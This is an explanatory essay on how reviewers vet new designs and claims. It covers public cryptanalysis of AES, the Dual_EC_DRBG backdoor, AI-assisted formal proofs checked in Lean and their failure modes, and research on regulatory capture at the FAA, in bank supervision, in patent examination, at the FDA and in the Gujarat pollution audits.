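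Trust in an engineer also rests mostly on earlier work, so it is more reliable for familiar tasks than for new ones. The FAA can examine the record of a designee who has checked fuel pumps for twenty years, but nobody had a comparable record with software that used the stabiliser as MCAS did. The FAA tends to delegate new technology because its own staff don't understand it, but a designee's reputation is least useful for judging that kind of work. The FAA can still insist on a plain explanation of what the new system can do to the aircraft and what happens when a sensor fails, and it can bring in outside specialists if it cannot judge the answers.

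Airworthiness certificates suit delegation better than type certificates do. Inspectors make the same sort of judgement hundreds of times a year, so the FAA can compare Boeing's findings with its own. For a new design, the FAA could redo a random sample of the designees' findings. If it redid 60 and found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in twenty of all the findings were wrong. But a sample of 60 from many thousands would probably not include the finding on MCAS. The FAA has to pick out findings like that one deliberately, which it can do only if somebody has told it what is new in the design.

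## Public attack and machine-checked proof: cryptography and mathematics

The FAA's method depends on its judgement of Boeing's engineers. Cryptographers often can't trust a designer that much, because someone who designs a code may want to read other people's messages. Before they rely on a design, they publish it and invite anyone to try to break it. Mathematicians have a method that needs even less trust: a small program checks every step of a proof. In 2026 they used it on proofs far too long for a person to read.

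### The AES competition

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for a new cipher, a method of scrambling data with a secret key. Keys for the existing standard, DES, had only 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key by brute force in 56 hours. Many cryptographers had also distrusted DES from the start. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, had influenced the design in the 1970s, and IBM, which developed it, kept some of the reasons secret until 1994. (They turned out to be respectable. IBM had protected the cipher against an attack that academics published only around 1990.)

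NIST invited designs from around the world for the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish how their cipher worked, explain their choices and give up royalties if they won. Fifteen ciphers qualified in August 1998, and cryptographers spent the next two years trying to break them. The entrants did much of the attacking, since they had the skill and a good reason to discredit their rivals. When Deutsche Telekom's team presented its cipher, Magenta, at the first conference, other cryptographers there worked out an attack before the conference ended.

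Attackers who fail to break a cipher can still learn something about it by attacking weakened versions. Rijndael, the entry of the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, repeats its scrambling steps for at least ten rounds. By 2000 the best published attacks on the ten-round version reached six or seven rounds. The remaining three or four are a rough measure of its safety margin.

NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 and published a long report of its reasons. It considered all five finalists secure enough. Serpent, another finalist, had a larger security margin, but Rijndael ran well on everything from large computers to smart cards. NIST's staff had to recognise a good attack when somebody showed them one, which is much easier than finding it, so they did not have to be the best codebreakers.

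The security margin of AES has held for a quarter of a century. In July 2026 the AI model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best-known attack on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. The full cipher has at least three more rounds, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack affects no system in use.

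### A generator that somebody might be able to predict

NIST held no competition for Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four random-number generators in a standard it published in 2006. The NSA had supplied the design. Secret keys are random numbers, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys that people make with it.

The generator uses points on an elliptic curve, which mathematicians can add much as they add numbers, so 3 × *Q* means *Q* + *Q* + *Q*. *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor* explains that multiplying a point by a known number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is very hard. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*, and the generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step, it drops 16 bits from the first coordinate of *s* × *Q* and outputs the rest, then takes the first coordinate of *s* × *P* as its next secret number.

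Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which *P* = *e* × *Q*. That person sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and so recovers the point *s* × *Q*. Multiplying it by *e* gives

*e* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*e* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*,

which contains the next secret number and therefore all the later ones.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack at a conference in August 2007. They accused nobody, because they could not tell whether anyone knew *e*. But the standard did not explain where its two points came from, and NIST left the generator in place for more than six years. In September 2013, newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) describes reports of a programme costing $250 million a year, meant in part to "insert vulnerabilities" into other people's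 systems, with Dual EC as an example. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and withdrew it in April 2014. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knows *e*. But in 2015 researchers found that intruders had put their own *Q* into firewalls made by Juniper, which showed that the danger was real.

Public scrutiny had worked, since two outsiders, Shumow and Ferguson, explained the weakness about a year after publication. NIST failed at the next step, because nobody there had to answer them. In the AES competition, a cipher with a known weakness would have lost to a rival. An outside committee that included the cryptographer Ron Rivest concluded in 2014 that NIST had depended too heavily on the NSA's expertise, a condition close to regulatory capture. The committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and sometimes reject it.

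### Where the curve seeds came from

After 2013 people also looked again at the elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000, which secure much of the web. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, explains that the designers started each curve from an arbitrary number, called a seed, which they ran through a scrambling function to set the curve's parameters. Nobody can work backwards through that function from a desired curve to a seed, but a designer can try many seeds. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, about a million tries would find one, and the published seed would look no different from any other.

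The NSA had provided the seeds, which its employee Jerry Solinas had reportedly generated in 1997. Schneier on Security's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) recounts that Solinas later tried to reconstruct the phrase behind them but had forgotten it. Valsorda offered a reward to anyone who could recover it.

Searchers relied on an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and for three years nobody claimed the reward. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal Claude model had worked out the answer in under half an hour. According to Anthropic, the seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the clock. Valsorda reported that month, in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, that he had reproduced the result. This origin makes a backdoor much less plausible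 but does not strictly rule it out, because a forger could have tried many starting times. The seeds look like the work of an engineer who needed a few random numbers and did not expect anyone to ask about them, and a written note in 1997 would have prevented much of the suspicion.

### What years of failed attacks are worth

In 2016 NIST opened another competition, for methods that would withstand quantum computers. One entry, SIKE, let two computers agree on a secret key by a method that cryptographers had studied since 2011. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept it in the competition for further study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the University of Leuven in Belgium, posted an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

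The attack relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997, so anybody could have found the attack at any time while SIKE looked safe, but hardly anyone who knew the theorem had been thinking about cryptography. Like the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment, who made mistakes on the same inputs, cryptographers with similar training can all miss the same attack, and adding more of them does not help much. Anyone who cites the number of years a design has survived should also say who was trying to break it.

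SIKE never became a standard, so NIST avoided a false approval, though it had not expected the break. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, they combined it with an older method, so that an attacker would have had to break both.

AI is becoming a new kind of attacker. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that HAWK, a digital signature scheme in a later NIST competition, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The Next Web reports that Claude Mythos Preview halved HAWK's effective key strength in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving it would cut an attack of 2<sup>128</sup> steps, for example, to 2<sup>64</sup>. This is good news for public attack as a vetting method, because Claude found the weakness while HAWK was still a candidate.

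### Certifying an argument that nobody has read

Failed attacks, however many, cannot prove that a cipher is secure. A mathematical proof can settle a claim about every case, but only if it contains no mistake. *Formally Verified Mathematics* (Avigad and Harrison, 2014) describes how to remove doubt about mistakes by writing the proof as a formal derivation, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule.

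Take a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. It needs the definitions 2 = 1 + 1, 3 = 2 + 1 and 4 = 3 + 1, and a rule that lets anyone move brackets:

2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4.

A program can check each step of a proof by matching symbols against the definitions and the rule that the step uses. This requires no understanding of numbers or of where the argument is going. If the axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths, the last line is true, however long the proof is. The program, called the kernel, can be small enough for people to study closely. The proof's author need not be competent or honest, because the kernel will reject any step that breaks the rules.

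Human referees have trouble checking very long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual greengrocer's pile of oranges. The proof was about 300 pages long and relied on large computer calculations. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for about four years. They reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the calculations, and the editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005.

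Hales had already started a project to formalize the proof. His team found and repaired mistakes in the published version, and finished in 2014. The kernel of the main proof checker has only about 400 lines. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. The formal proof removed the referees' last 1% of doubt, but few mathematicians would do that much work to formalize a proof.

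AI has since reduced the human work needed to write machine-checked proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely by itself, took 11 days to write a 13-million-line proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs with its own checker. In the 1990s, mathematicians needed months to check the original 129-page proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from what mathematicians expect. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and came with a four-page note but no paper. Reading it at one line a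 second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

Lean's users certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes their checks. Dozens of people compiled the files, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They worked from an exported copy so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

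Other people had written the statement that Alpöge and Claude had to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal version sixteen months earlier, and experts had examined it before anyone had a proof to defend. The 1714 Longitude Act was much less exact, and Harrison and Maskelyne were still arguing about what it required after the watch had been tested at sea.

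On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, making it some 220 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted it after five hours. Its theorems have the same statements as the originals, so people who had already examined those statements did not need to examine them again.

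Mathematicians could be sure the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, wrote a 265-page guide with the help of AI. The 22 November version reduces the main step to thirteen assumptions, proves none of them outright, and relies on the Lean files for the rest.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects that believing a result because Lean accepts it is "basically an appeal to authority". That is fair, but believing a referee is also an appeal to authority, and other people can repeat Lean's check exactly, without having to trust the inventor. They may need a powerful computer, though, and may have to borrow it from the inventor. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, to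 look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he could not vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores.

### What people still have to check

A formal proof can be valid and still prove the wrong statement. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The example is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. An expert would notice this error in two lines of code, but such errors are much harder to find when the statement is long. Axiom, an AI company, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not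 met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

A hurried reader may also assume that a Lean file proves more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. By Xena's count of the theorems, 290 of them came with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof does not follow the argument in the written proof. Lean's check still certifies the formal theorem, but not the written argument. They also show that no computer method can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical prose. As with Rice's theorem, this limit applies to the general case, and an expert can still read a particular theorem and decide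 what it means.

People must also accept the axioms. If the axioms contradict one another, every statement follows from them, including false ones, and the checker will correctly accept each proof. Even excellent logicians have made this mistake. In 1902, as the second volume of Gottlob Frege's major work was going to press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that one of his axioms led to a contradiction. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, a relative of the system Lean uses, had a similar flaw, which Jean-Yves Girard discovered in the early 1970s. Authors can also slip in an axiom that assumes the hard part of the proof. Rute (2025) warned other Lean users that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust". Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it adds none of its own.

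Finally, the checker may have a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI help, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture predicts that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. A separate checker, nanoda, also accepted it, because Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug. Lean (2026) warned that a malicious program could use the kernel's bug to make it accept any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report.

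Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival system, Isabelle, argued in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. He also knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that the first had missed, and compared having one to towing a spare car that doesn't start either. Within days, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, had a partial answer. An AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. Because these mistakes were found by deliberately searching for bugs, they don't show how often a second checker catches errors in ordinary use, but they do show that the two programs often fail differently.

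Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, has since supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Although the old kernel checked that proof, a false theorem could now get through only if an error made the old kernel wrongly accept the proof about con-leche and also made con-leche accept the theorem. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) adds that the compiler could still introduce bugs, so the developers made another version in a different programming language. Both versions were among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

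### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Programmers can also use formal proof on software, though this used to take years of expert work, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) points out. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many other programs use. Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs cover the compiled code. Reviewers therefore don't have to check that the compiled code matches the source, a task that gave Huawei's reviewers much trouble.

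The researchers avoided most of the work of writing specifications, which Wentworth had expected to be as hard as writing the code. Google already ran "fuzz" tests on these libraries, which feed a program vast numbers of odd inputs to see whether any crash it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the researchers converted these tests into formal specifications automatically. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. Testing could not have shown this, because the number of such inputs has about 160 million digits. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, and prepared fixes.

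The proofs guarantee less than the full security of these libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points used to test the libraries, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most laptops and phones use other processors, for which a compiler produces different code. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the tests never call. They also don't show that a library works correctly, since an image library that turned every photograph black without crashing would pass.

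A more ambitious specification can still omit the property that matters. In 2005 researchers proved that the procedure for joining a protected wifi network keeps the network's key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef showed that an attacker could make devices install the same key twice, which exposed some of their traffic. The proof was still correct, because the key stayed secret, but the researchers had not required that a device install each key only once.

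### Why most physical inventions have no complete specification

Nobody can describe the workings of a human body as exactly as programmers can describe what each instruction does. To prove thalidomide safe, Merrell would have needed a list of everything a drug must never do to a fetus, and a set of axioms about embryos from which to show that thalidomide did none of those things. Nobody in 1961, including Frances Kelsey, could have written that list.

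Engineers understand metal far better than pharmacologists understand embryos, but a proof about an aircraft applies only to the equations used to model it. If those equations leave out the stress at the corners of a Comet's windows, the aircraft can break up even though the proof is correct. Only tests and experience can show whether the equations fit the aircraft.

People may also ask for the wrong thing. A reader of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* lists the gaps between what someone wants, what they say they want, what somebody else writes in Lean, and what they should have wanted. Boeing could perhaps have proved that MCAS would push the nose down whenever its sensor reported too high an angle, which is what MCAS did on both of the flights that crashed.

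Parts of a physical invention can still have exact specifications. The British reactor inspectors wanted network signals to travel only outwards from the EPR's main protection system. An engineer could state that rule precisely and prove that a design obeys it, but someone would then have to check that the wiring installed at Hinkley Point matches the design.

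## How reviewers come to serve those they review

Regulatory capture is the process by which a reviewer comes to serve the interests of those it reviews. Nobody can influence a proof checker by offering it a job or cutting its budget, but the other methods of vetting depend on people, who may like the applicant's engineers, need its help, or hope to work for it one day. An honest mistake that helps a company is not capture, but a long run of mistakes that all help the same side may be.

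Money is the most obvious cause. Reviewers may go easy on a company that could hire them, and an agency may go easy on an industry that pays its fees. But reviewers can reach a company's conclusions without wanting anything from it, because the company supplied all their information. FAA staff were in roughly this position with MCAS, which Boeing's designees had assessed on their behalf. Reviewers who talk to designers every week may come to share their outlook, including their idea of which risks matter. Politicians, who control an agency's budget, can also press it to favor an industry. These causes need different remedies, since a ban on taking jobs in the industry would not help a reviewer who has seen only the company's data.

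### Stigler's charge and the standard of proof

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, makes the best-known case that capture is normal. Stigler argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Suppose a rule costs ten million customers $5 each and brings five companies $10 million each. Every company will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but few customers would give up an afternoon to save $5.

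Stigler thought that industries mainly wanted protection from competitors. He pointed out that the board that licensed American airlines had not admitted any new major carriers since 1938. He also found that in the 1930s American states tended to set lower weight limits for lorries where the railways had more traffic to lose to them, and higher limits where many farmers owned lorries. A gatekeeper that keeps newcomers out makes false rejections. Critics of the FAA and the FDA more often worry about false approvals, but an agency could make both mistakes by being lenient with established companies and strict with their rivals.

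Daniel Carpenter and David Moss replied in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people allege capture far more often than they show it. A rule can help an industry and the public at once. Strict drug trials, for example, protect established companies from weaker competitors and patients from useless drugs. Carpenter and Moss therefore ask accusers to define the public interest in terms that others can dispute, and to show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. Accusers must also show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Even a captured regulator may be worth keeping if the capture is "weak", meaning that it reduces the good the regulator does without leaving the public worse off than no regulation would, as "strong" capture does.

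This is a fair standard for an accusation. It is less useful to someone designing an agency, because reviewers who know only what a company tells them can approve a dangerous product even if no one intends it.

### Banks that measured their own risk

The more complicated an invention is, the more easily an applicant can steer its reviewers without telling a lie. Suppose an estimate of risk comes from multiplying ten figures, each of which could reasonably be 5% higher or lower. An applicant who picks the low figure every time ends up with

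0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 60%

of the middle estimate. A reviewer could go through all ten figures and find nothing worth objecting to.

German banks had a similar opportunity from 2007. A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers default. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Under the international rules known as Basel II, a bank could use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Supervisors had to approve the models for each group of loans before the bank could use them to set its capital.

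Because the approvals took years, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) could compare loans whose capital requirement depended on the bank's own estimate of default risk with loans whose requirement did not. For the first group, banks predicted on average that 1.8% of loans would default within a year, but between 2.1% and 3.0% did in each year from 2008 to 2012. For the second group, they predicted 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. The financial crisis can't explain the difference, since both groups went through it.

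Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks at once. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold. That bank's estimate was 22% to 29% lower. Yet banks charged more interest on the loans they had rated as safer, 8.8% against 7.9%, which suggests that they knew the real risk. By the paper's rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

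Supervisors would have had trouble noticing this at any one bank. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers, each with a true annual default risk of 0.4%, but reports the risk as 0.3%, so it predicts three defaults a year instead of four. Even at the true rate, three or fewer borrowers would default in about 43% of years. The supervisors also had some reason to trust the models they approved, which were better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, although a model can rank borrowers correctly and still underestimate the risk of every one.

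Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they found that banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when the new rules began to apply to those loans. But the shortfall was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before, so the models seem to have become less reliable once they determined how much capital a bank needed. The study also found a pattern similar to the one Stigler described. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks, mostly the largest, adopted the expensive new method, and they then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest.

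By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study establishes what the rules were meant to achieve and that the results moved away from that goal in the banks' favour. It infers the banks' intentions from their incentives, and it has no evidence that any supervisor wanted to help them. The cause looks to be almost entirely the information problem.

### Patent examiners and their next employers

The influence of future jobs is easier to detect among patent examiners, because each decision has one examiner's name on it. Many examiners leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at the law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

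Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The result held after the researchers controlled for differences in how generous examiners were and how good firms' applications were. Examiners are also unlikely to have chosen the stronger applications, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality.

An examiner who admires a firm's work might both approve its applications and want to work there. To test this explanation, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that did not hire the examiner but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did. These firms also received 6.2% to 11% more grants. Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such favour.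 The extra leniency was also greatest in years when firms were hiring. Admiration for one firm's work does not explain any of these findings very well. Patents granted to a future employer also seem to have been worse, since other patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

The damage to the patent system as a whole was probably small, because examiners who went on to such jobs handled only 7% of the applications and each joined just one of many firms.

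Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann works, presented the study as proof of a quid pro quo, a favour in exchange for a job. The paper is more cautious, noting that a tacit understanding or a social norm would leave the same pattern. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why the distinction matters for enforcement. A bribe requires an agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, but an examiner can notice whom the firms have hired before and act accordingly without any agreement.

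Evidence from other agencies is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research that found no sign of capture among bank examiners, and a study that found law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) hired its harsher prosecutors. Prosecutors can show future employers useful skills by winning hard cases, while patent examiners who reject a firm's application mostly annoy the firm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also reports that effects vary by agency, and mentions an argument that the heads of the SEC's divisions may pick up cultural biases through the revolving door. Such biases could exist even if no one were looking for a job.

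### Drug-review deadlines

Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines. By 2008 the fees covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs, and the FDA aimed to decide 90% of ordinary applications within ten months. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

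In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted withdrawals and boxed warnings as severe safety problems. The FDA disputed the data and identified mistakes. Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" boxed warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* puts the corrected figures at 15% of 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

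The correction did not change the conclusion, but those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 turned out to be errors, the difference would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so disputes over a few warnings mattered a great deal.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same link in data covering more years. They suggested that rushed reviewers skimp on the last stages of the work, such as deciding what goes on the label. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the new study still contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With clean data, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency was again defending its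 own record, but the objection about alternative explanations is serious. Reviewers may take until the deadline on the drugs that worry them most, and those drugs would cause more trouble no matter when the FDA approved them.

Some support for the effect of haste comes from outside the American system. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. The drugs approved during these surges also had more reports of serious harm. If that is right, hurrying is dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of capture, because drug companies do not decide when months end or holidays fall. The official deadlines did come from a bargain between Congress, the industry and patients' groups, but a company whose drug has to leave the market has not obviously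 got what it wanted from them.

### Aduhelm

In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When more data came in, one trial seemed to show a small benefit at a high dose, while the other still showed none. From that summer, FDA staff and Biogen studied the results in a joint working group. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them in a year. The true number is unknown because the FDA didn't keep complete records.

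The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. The agency drafted one paragraph that its staff later asked Biogen to move into the company's section. When the advisers met in November 2020, ten of the eleven voted that the favourable trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. FDA statisticians had objected that the two trials contradicted each other.

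The FDA considered ordinary approval for nine months. In April 2021, after a council of its own experts reacted badly to this, it switched to accelerated approval, relying on the drug's effect on plaque in the brain. It spent three weeks reviewing the drug on that basis and approved it in June. Three of the advisers resigned. The label covered everyone with Alzheimer's, though the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. Biogen's staff had private doubts about such a broad label, but the company had "NO plan to push back". Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

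The congressional investigation took 18 months and covered more than 500,000 pages. Democratic staff wrote the report, but the FDA's internal review had already found that a joint briefing document was the wrong approach when the agency's offices disagreed so sharply. The review also found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects", but that the contacts before the advisers' meeting were appropriate. According to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022), the agency maintained that its officials had acted appropriately and had begun to make the recommended changes.

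Medicare, the public insurer that would have paid for most patients, decided in 2022 to cover the drug only in clinical trials, and few people ever took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the trial meant to confirm that it worked. The company said its reasons had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the approval was wrong. Without the trial, nobody is likely to find out whether it was. The FDA's bet on plaque later gained some support when lecanemab, another drug that clears it, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial.

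According to the findings in the report's summary, officials spent a year helping a company interpret its data and then had to judge the result. Patients' groups were also pressing hard for a treatment. The findings include no bribe or promise of a job. A shared outlook explains these events better than money does, though it is difficult to prove what the officials would have concluded if they had worked less closely with the company.

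### The auditors of Gujarat

Most research on capture has to rely on events that nobody planned as a test. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) instead reports a randomised trial of a remedy, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 a court order had required the state's more polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions three times a year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. But a factory could still buy an audit for less than the measurements would cost, so some auditors were probably not taking them all. The regulator thought the reports were useless and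 barely read them.

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions (Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, one of the study's funders) to a new auditing system for two years. Each of those factories had to accept a randomly chosen auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. The fee was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineers from an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

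The other factories kept the old system, and the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of them. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. For particulates, the auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit when 59% actually were, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

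Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories cut the most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

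This is the strongest evidence available that a regulator can undo capture by changing who chooses and pays the checker. The experiment can't show which part of the package was responsible, although the second-year results suggest that paying for accuracy helped. Many gatekeepers also lack the experiment's means of checking a report, which was to have a second engineer measure the same chimney a fortnight later. The FAA, for example, could not have used any instrument to check whether an engineer's judgement about MCAS was correct.

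### Cooling-off periods, published dissent and rival reviewers

Many governments make officials wait before they take certain jobs in the industry they regulated. Tabakovic and Wollmann decline to recommend such a rule based on their results, because it might deter talented people from becoming examiners, and the hope of a good job later may make examiners work harder. Officials seem to care about these restrictions, but also to find ways around them. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found that the salaries of US federal employees bunch just below the level at which some of the rules begin to apply, as if people were giving up pay to keep their options open.

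An agency can also publish its reviewers' disagreements. The Aduhelm case is discouraging, because the advisers voted in public and a statistician's objections were in their briefing papers, yet the FDA approved the drug anyway. The objections were still useful to insurers and hospitals, which had to decide whether to cover or offer the drug. Publishing dissent probably helps most when somebody other than the agency can act on it.

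Medicare and the European Medicines Agency were in effect rival reviewers. The agency's experts recommended against approving Aduhelm in December 2021. A second opinion can also discourage an applicant from distorting its figures. Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk less for companies that had a credit rating from an outside agency, though only about 0.1% of the companies had one. They suggest that the banks expected supervisors to compare their risk estimates with the ratings.

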